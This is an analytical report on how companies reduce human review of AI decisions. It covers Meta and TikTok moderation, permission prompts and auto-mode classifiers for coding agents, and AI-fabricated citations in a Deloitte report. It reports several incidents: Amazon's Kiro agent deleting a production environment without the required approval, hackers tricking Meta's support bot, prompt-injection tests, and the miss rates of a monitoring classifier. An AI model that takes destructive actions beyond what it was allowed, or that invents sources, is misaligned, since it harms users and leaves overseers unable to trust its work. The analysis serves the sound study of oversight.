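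Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". He also said letting AI handle basic acne would free dermatologists for melanoma. Boyd, the state office's director, said members of the medical board had helped develop the acne pilot, which suggests that the state kept its promise in at least this case.

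Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that Utah approved three more pilots in October, all of which could eventually run without human review. Nolla can't move to sampling before 28 December 2026 because of its minimum stage lengths.

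## Meta and TikTok: replacing human moderators with AI

A social media company can usually decide by itself how many posts its staff check, whereas Nolla needs Utah's written approval before its physicians can check fewer prescriptions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok have both cut human moderators and given more of their work to AI. Both companies already used software for most removals, so the effect of the cuts depends on which decisions people were still making and whether the newer AI makes those decisions as well as people did.

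### From detection to appeal

Software handles Facebook posts first. It limits how quickly an account can post, which stops many bots, and it removes copies of material that Meta has already banned. AI models look for violations that Meta hasn't seen before. A model can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle reports from users, and software moves the most serious, fastest-spreading and most probable violations up their queue.

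Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes this process and counts removals in the EU from January to June 2025. The following year, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside reviewers.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
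| Restricted goods and services | 1.6 million | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

The automated share is as high as 81 per cent mainly because nearly half of the removals were spam. Without spam, it is 66 per cent. People apparently still made more than 85 per cent of the removals for bullying and for violence and incitement, where the same words can be a threat or a joke between friends. The table also leaves out every post that a reviewer read and decided to keep.

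A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform. In the EU, the user can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It hears complaints about posts a platform left up as well as posts and accounts it removed.

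### Who assumed that people would review posts

Meta is largely both developer and deployer. It used Google's Gemini for a time, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a June report in the Financial Times. Once Meta runs its own model, no supplier's terms of use can require it to keep human review. The remaining assumptions about safeguards are those Meta has presented to regulators and the public.

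In its 2025 EU report, Meta wrote that it used AI to extend human review "with appropriate oversight". It also wrote that people reviewed every notice of allegedly illegal content except duplicates, which received the same decision as the original notice. Users sent about 654,000 such notices in six months.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms process notices automatically, without a person reading each one, if they tell the sender they do so. For appeals to the platform, the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions and forbids making them by automated means alone. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year, and again before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Meta posts its risk assessments and the independent audits of its compliance under *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*.

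Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires a platform to reassess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to how its service works. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 6 per cent.

Neither law sets a minimum number of moderators. A platform can lawfully replace reviewers with AI if it assesses the risk, manages it properly and keeps people in charge of EU appeals. In the deployer's arithmetic, the fines raise *s*, the share of the harm the platform bears, but only if a regulator can find out that moderation has got worse.

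Meta has also begun to automate some of its internal reviews. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a plan to have AI instead of staff review the platform's privacy and societal risks. These reviews are separate from the assessments that EU law requires, but they are one place where an employee might have objected that a new feature needed more human oversight than Meta planned.

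### How Meta shifted the work

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) set out a plan to move to newer language models "over the next few years". Meta expected to need less human review where a model could easily do the work, and to use its experts on the most sensitive and difficult cases.

Meta (2026) announced the change more fully in March, saying it would rely less on the outside vendors that employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta said the AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and to areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics. Moving graphic content away from human reviewers spares them from looking at some of the worst material people post.

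In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would let AI take the lead only where the technology had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests", and promised to keep monitoring each model after launch. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta did not make the same promise for appeals over a single post.

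This resembles Utah's prescribing pilots in that Meta set a condition before it reduced review. But Meta also designs and grades the tests and decides whether it has passed, and it hasn't published a passing score.

In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The digital rights network APC reports in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that those laid off included members of integrity teams, which deal with hate speech, incitement and organised disinformation.

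The Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to people. Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says the newspaper relied on four people with knowledge of the matter and adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals.

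Some accounts exaggerate the plan. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the 90 per cent figure to content review as a whole and, in its headline, to staff. The other summaries apply it to review requests for certain types of content. The Decoder also places the first half of the shift in 2025, whereas the Chinese summary places it in 2026, which fits Meta's announcements better.

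By November, employees were describing "skeleton teams" to the Guardian. Some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. If these accounts are right, Meta reduced human review in some places and removed it in others.

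### What the 13 per cent measures

Meta told both newspapers that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more actual violations. Employees told the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. An insider in the Financial Times report complained that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), staff also said that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies.

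The 13 per cent is a relative reduction in errors. If human reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI would get 8.7 wrong, and if they got 30 wrong, it would get about 26 wrong. Meta hasn't published the underlying error rates, the mix of posts and languages in the test, or how it decided which answers were correct.

The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Before launch, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but it requires the model to outperform current methods, which include contractors working through a queue. Reviewers make more mistakes when they have less time. An AI might beat people who get 30 seconds per post but lose to the same people if they had two minutes. In that case, the comparison would partly measure how much reviewing time Meta paid for.

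A lower average error rate can also hide worse moderation of some posts. Suppose that human reviewers make mistakes on 10 per cent of all posts. An AI makes mistakes on 8 per cent of the fairly easy posts, which make up 95 per cent of the total, but on 20 per cent of the rest, which might be threats in a less common language. The overall error rate still falls to 8.6 per cent.

| Per million posts | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by AI |
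|---|---|---|
| 950,000 easier posts | 95,000 | 76,000 |
| 50,000 harder posts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All posts | 100,000 | 86,000 |

Mistakes fall by 14 per cent overall, close to Meta's figure, but double on the harder posts. The AI avoids 19,000 mistakes on easier posts and adds 5,000 on harder ones, so total harm rises if a mistake on a harder post does more than 3.8 times as much damage as one on an easier post. Leaving up a call to attack a neighbour's house may be much more than four times as bad as wrongly deleting a holiday photograph.

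Meta would probably not find the problem by checking 1,000 random posts. About 50 of them would be harder posts, on which human reviewers would make around five mistakes and the AI around ten, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Meta would have to sample the harder posts deliberately.

A group of this size is realistic. In the EU, violence and incitement accounted for 3 per cent of Facebook's removals and bullying for 6 per cent. The improvements by subject that Meta has publicised are all elsewhere. In early tests, its AI:

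- caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had found
- cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 per cent
- found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

These results are impressive, and a company that ignored them to protect reviewers' jobs would leave more people exposed to scams. The results don't show how well the AI recognises incitement. Meta says it tests every model before deployment, so it may have tested that too, but it hasn't published separate figures for incitement, bullying or hateful conduct.

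The employees' accounts also have weaknesses, because staff who fear for their jobs have reason to be critical, and people who deal with complaints see the AI's failures far more often than its successes. Human reviewers delete harmless posts too. Still, Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate, since an average would hide the trouble with nuance and other languages that the employees describe.

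### Error rates before and after

Meta also publishes measurements from live use. Since late 2025 it has reported enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It has long reported prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The later figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Measure | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
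|---|---|---|
| Correct removals, Facebook | over 90% | about 91% |
| Correct removals, Instagram | over 87% | about 92% |
| Prevalence of adult nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Wrongful removals fell from about 13 per cent of all removals to 8 per cent on Instagram and barely changed on Facebook. Meta attributes a fall in the prevalence of nudity to language models and a rise in violent content to real-world events. Prevalence in most other areas stayed about the same. If replacing reviewers had caused a general collapse in moderation by June, we would expect to see some sign of it in these figures.

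However, a loss of precision in a small category could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If the worldwide mix of removals resembled the EU's and precision for violence and incitement fell from 90 per cent to 70, overall precision would drop by only 0.6 of a percentage point.

Precision also doesn't measure how many violations stay up. If 1,000 posts break the rules in a month and Meta removes 500 posts, 450 of them correctly, its precision is 90 per cent and it misses 550 violations. If it removes only 300 posts the next month, 276 of them correctly, and the number of violations is the same, its precision rises to 92 per cent but it misses 724.

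Prevalence figures should reveal such a decline if Meta measures consistently, but they depend on who labels the sample. When Meta changed how it trained reviewers in late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the same report, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so the mid-2026 figures probably rest partly on AI labels. If the model that measures violations misses the same coded insult as the model that removes them, Meta won't count the insult in its statistics or send it to reviewers.

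Similar problems can arise in training. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, which included decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Slang and code words keep changing, so Meta will need new human decisions to train and test the models. Some of the reviewers it is letting go made such decisions in their ordinary work.

Automated moderation can also make many mistakes at once, because a software fault can affect every user until somebody notices, while a tired reviewer affects one queue. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

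The March announcement also included a tool outside moderation, an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. Hutchinson reports that in June, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human help-desk staff fall for tricks too, so this doesn't prove that they would have done better, but Meta's checks before launch evidently missed a serious weakness.

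Most outside evidence on moderation predates the largest shift to AI. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70 per cent of them, according to Euronews (2026). As with insurance appeals, people are more likely to pursue strong cases, so this is not an error rate, and it combines several platforms. Still, it suggests that moderation was missing a good deal of hate speech while many more people were involved, so the old system is a low standard for the new one to beat. The same figures for the year to March 2027 would tell us more about the effects of the replacement, particularly if the centre separated them by platform and language.

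### TikTok's cuts in London

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that workers are fighting the dismissals. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from material that gets past the software, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

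TikTok points out that its moderation is already mostly automated. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection. The rest could still be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 60,000 a day.

The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that TikTok can do without the moderators, because it covers only videos that TikTok removed. If TikTok dismissed every moderator without replacing them, the figure would rise to 100 per cent, even if all the videos they used to catch stayed online. It would be better to compare how many violations users see, or how long dangerous videos stay up, before and after the cuts.

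The British duty to reassess risk applies if the cuts significantly change how TikTok operates, and losing hundreds of moderators sounds significant. TikTok might answer that it is only extending a system that already makes nearly all removals, but that answer would have the same flaw as the 97 per cent figure. A useful risk assessment would run the new system on videos that the London moderators removed, without showing it their decisions, and count how many it missed. It would also include videos that the moderators had rightly kept and count how many the system removed, since a system could catch every violation by deleting everything.

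Ouazar's account is good evidence of what moderators did, but it can't establish how well the AI does the same job. A moderator sees what the software failed to catch, and TikTok may have improved the software since she left.

### Cost, policy change or better AI

Meta says it is replacing reviewers to improve quality, and denies that it is doing so to save money. The Financial Times' sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year, and heise online says informants believe the main purpose is to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. A saving of $3 billion, for example, would cover only about 2 per cent of that, so cuts to moderation can't finance much of the investment. A saving that large would still give Meta a strong reason to move quickly.

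A Reuters investigation in August into Project OT, a plan to reorganise Meta around AI, provides better evidence of cost pressure. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta confirmed that the project aimed partly to cut costs, and that some scenarios would have shrunk certain teams by up to 60 per cent. But the project was not specifically about moderation. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta said that the project excluded several major units and declined to say which teams faced the deepest cuts, so we don't know whether reviewers were among them.

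Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of layoffs planned for November. Reuters could not establish why, though internal data showed that the AI agents were producing far more code without a matching increase in new features. Zuckerberg later told staff that the technology had not advanced as fast as he expected. This shows that Meta based its planned staff cuts partly on what it expected AI to be able to do soon. The cancellation is also some evidence that Meta would change course when the technology disappointed, at least on cuts it had not yet made.

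Policy change explains part of Meta's earlier record. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and focus its automated searches on illegal and severe content. By August 2025, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer, whether people or AI make the decisions. The improvement also came before the 2026 rollout, so it isn't evidence for replacing reviewers. A change in the rules doesn't explain the 2026 cuts well either, because Meta said its Community Standards would stay the same.

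Better AI partly explains the shift. When Meta announced it in March, before the May layoffs and the June reports, the company already had test results for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Improved technology might be a sufficient explanation if Meta had reduced human review only in those areas, but it doesn't explain the speed as well. Meta had described a careful change over several years, yet three months later AI was reportedly doing half of the work humans had done, and employees thought this was too fast. Cost pressure is the most likely reason Meta moved faster than it had described, although the evidence for this comes mainly from anonymous employees and from a plan that may not have included reviewers.

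TikTok's motives are less clear. It had automated most removals before it announced the London cuts, so the cuts could reflect better software, a wish to save on wages, or both. Comparing Meta or TikTok with a similar platform that adopted the same AI but kept its moderators would help separate these explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that they argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be highly transparent. For Meta, this could mean publishing error rates for each language and type of violation, including the violations it missed, measured on a sample that people labelled without seeing the AI's decisions. Meta would have to employ enough reviewers who know those languages to label the sample.

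## Companies using coding agents: approval of each action

Managers at Meta and TikTok decided how much of the work people would review. When a company uses a coding agent, the reviewer is usually an engineer who wants the task finished and can often choose how often the agent must get approval. Pressure to produce more can therefore weaken the review without any manager deciding to cut it.

A coding agent combines a language model with a programmer's tools. If an engineer asks it to fix a bug in a payment page, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad suggestions do no damage unless somebody follows them, an agent can delete a database on its own.

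### The cost of approving everything

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt. The agent shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before every file change and command. Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Suppose an engineer gets 200. They take 33 minutes at ten seconds each, or three hours and 20 minutes at a minute each, which is closer to what a complicated command needs. An engineer running three agents at once, with 200 decisions from each, would need ten hours a day at a minute per decision.

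*How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes an Amazon product for which thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code. If 1,000 agents each asked for approval once a minute, Amazon would need about 167 people working continuously to spend ten seconds on each request.

A company has more reason to review each of an agent's actions than an insurer has to review denials carefully, because a deleted database usually hurts the company itself. But the engineer who spends time on the review may not be the one who has to repair the database. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some coders let agents make more decisions alone, partly because it saves time.

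### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts or users behind either figure, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who was using the tool. Anthropic interprets the 97 per cent as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

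A high approval rate may reflect careless review, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose that 1,000 requests include two dangerous commands. An engineer who rejects only those two approves 99.8 per cent. A colleague who approves both dangerous commands, but rejects 30 harmless requests because the agent is going about the task the wrong way, has a lower approval rate of 97 per cent.

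The rate also excludes sessions with no permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active command-line users had given standing approval to some commands, often very broad ones. The 97 per cent rate therefore includes few prompts from the users who trust the agent most.

More experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. In the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and those with 750 sessions more than 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber. The study came out in February, so users with 750 sessions must have averaged around five a day. Such heavy users may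 have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching lets a user stop an agent that is spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but it is much less useful against a deletion that takes a second.

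### Dangerous commands planted among the prompts

Anthropic has since directly tested how well people review each action. It paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

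The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode caught 937, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later results. Nobody cut the testers' budget or staffing partway through, so the drop looks more like habituation, which is related to automation bias, than cost pressure.

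The testers weren't protecting their own code, and an engineer whose database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But real engineers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match auto mode on these commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

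Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

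On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, while large business customers still had to opt in. It also stopped charging those subscribers for the extra computing used by auto mode's checks. For routine coding, Anthropic has therefore replaced a safeguard that took up skilled workers' time with one that requires almost no time or money from deployers and appears to work better. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

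### How experienced programmers oversee agents

Permission prompts are only one part of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who used agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing the finished code.

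The programmers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but code can pass every test and still not work properly. Dhanorkar and colleagues concluded that the programmers aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". That is what one would expect from people short of time, but the interviews can't show how many errors got through as a result.

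Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, because programmers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. All were fairly experienced with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which seems likely.

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Many of the plan rejections probably concern design rather than danger, so the gap doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that people still read what they are approving when the decision is big enough to be worth their attention.

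### Amazon's outages

Amazon both develops the coding agent Kiro and deploys it among its own engineers. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

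Amazon blamed user error, citing "misconfigured access controls", and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the error affected how the agent was supervised. Kiro normally needs two people's approval to put a change into effect, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than intended, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. The access settings apparently let the agent act without the required approval, which is a different failure from a tired reviewer approving a change. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

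Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one, customers couldn't check out for about six hours. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among several factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one omitted the reference to AI.

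Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected part of its first report. The evidence therefore establishes that AI tools contributed to one incident in December and one in March, but not that AI-written code took down the shop.

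According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. But Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. If this rule covered all changes, with or without AI, Amazon could have tightened review without adding a requirement specific to engineers using AI.

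### Job cuts and output targets

Amazon was under cost pressure. It laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

Amazon also pushed its engineers to use AI and produce more. Leaders set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Most teams in the retail division were to triple their software release speed, and at least 25 were to increase output tenfold, according to an internal document obtained by Business Insider and reported by People Matters. Amazon tracked weekly releases per engineer across more than 2,100 teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among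 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). Landymore, in *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark*, summarises New York Times interviews with engineers who said they had to do more work on tighter deadlines.

The layoffs came before both sets of incidents, as they must have if cost-cutting contributed. But no published document connects a layoff or a target to a skipped or rushed review. The known causes were an overly broad permission and an outdated wiki page. More staff might have corrected either in time, but that is speculation. After both episodes, Amazon reportedly strengthened this safeguard by requiring more review, though nobody outside the company knows how thorough those reviews were.

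At least some engineers continued to check the agents' work closely. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, quotes a programmer, Dina, who said her job was now mostly fixing what AI had broken and that using AI didn't make her much faster. An engineer in her position who also had to triple her output would have an obvious reason to check the agents' work less closely.

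Amazon's senior engineers later criticised such targets in an October memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. They also wrote that these measures correlate well with results that matter, and that they expected this to continue for some time. The memo supports the idea that output targets can do harm, but the engineers didn't concede in it that the targets caused the outages.

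### Amazon's argument against repeated approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, argued that having a person approve an agent's actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do it well at first but soon do it poorly. He compared them with nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency.

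Brandwine was arguing from experience, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits what he described. His company has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells agents and wants its own engineers to use them more. If attention fails because people see too many requests, companies could show them fewer instead of removing the person. Amazon responded to the December outage by requiring peer review for production access, which relies on people at the point where a mistake does the most damage.

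Brandwine's alternative is to limit what an agent can do and make a named person responsible for it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. This gives engineers a reason to set agents up carefully, but the named person may find out about a bad action only after it has happened.

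### Narrow permissions and automatic checks

Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone paying attention. Amazon uses fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent, and further limits that it generates for each task. If Kiro hadn't had permission to delete that environment in December, nobody would have needed to notice the deletion in time. The Next Web points out that none of these layers is foolproof. They also take work to maintain, and employees want agents with broad access because those agents can do more.

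Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by risk. The agent can read files freely and edit those within its project, where engineers can easily reverse a change. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

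Anthropic's early tests of the two-stage classifier show that automatic checks also trade off safety against convenience. The fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. An engineer whose agent takes 200 ordinary actions a day would therefore get less than one false alarm a day on average, instead of 17.

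The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Later, after the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

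Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's checks, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance.

Checking finished code can catch different faults than approving each action does. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon method that combines AI with automated reasoning, a mathematical way of checking software, to find very rare bugs. The method wouldn't help if an agent used correct code to delete the wrong environment.

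### Selective approval and time for reviewers

A company can also require human approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage. If five of an engineer's 200 daily requests affect production systems, reviewing each of those for a full minute takes five minutes a day, compared with 33 minutes for a ten-second glance at all 200. This approach depends on sorting the requests correctly, because nobody will look at a dangerous one that the system has labelled routine.

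*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide how much review an agent needs. The company first states how reliable the agent and its reviewers must be together. It then compares rules for sending cases to a person, picks the cheapest one that meets the target, and tests that rule on cases it hasn't used before. The company can also cap the risk of severe losses, which matters for coding agents because one deletion can outweigh thousands of correct edits.

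The test of the method used 750 audits of patient records, not coding tasks. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

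Companies that use auto mode have often moved human review to the end of the task. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work alone (overnight at Nuro), and engineers review the finished pull requests. Reviewing at the end interrupts people less, but it comes too late to stop an action that affects a live system, and engineers still have more pull requests to review as agents produce more.

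That growth takes up engineers' time. Suppose a team of ten engineers releases 20 changes a week and one colleague spends half an hour checking each change, for a total of ten hours. If releases triple and each change needs two reviewers, checking takes 60 hours a week, or six hours per engineer. A manager who sets the higher target without setting aside those hours is relying on shorter reviews. Amazon's memo lists code reviews among the activities teams have counted to measure throughput, and that count rises when reviewers spend less time on each change.

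## Consultancies and law firms: checking AI-written documents

A client who hires a consultancy or law firm is paying partly for checked work, whereas a shopper never sees the code review behind a website. Lawyers also owe duties to the court, and an American lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations. If organisations skipped review mainly for lack of money, the richest of these firms should rarely skip it. Failures are also easy to confirm, because anyone can look up whether a cited book or judgment exists.

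### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, such as paused benefits. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

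The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. According to Newsday, he said an invented quotation from a judge troubled him more, because it misstated the law to a government relying on the report.

Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department on 2 September, after the Australian Financial Review had asked about four of the sources. DEWR had agreed to one use of AI, analysing the system's code, after Deloitte set out the risks and precautions. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". Deloitte did not mention client approval for either task. The invented sources came from this later work, which probably looked too clerical to need a risk assessment.

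In the same letter, Deloitte said that it had trained everyone on the team to check AI outputs against source materials, and that the team's review had corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter six weeks later, Deloitte Australia's chief executive apologised to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if staff read through the references without looking them up. Deloitte did not blame a budget or a deadline in either letter.

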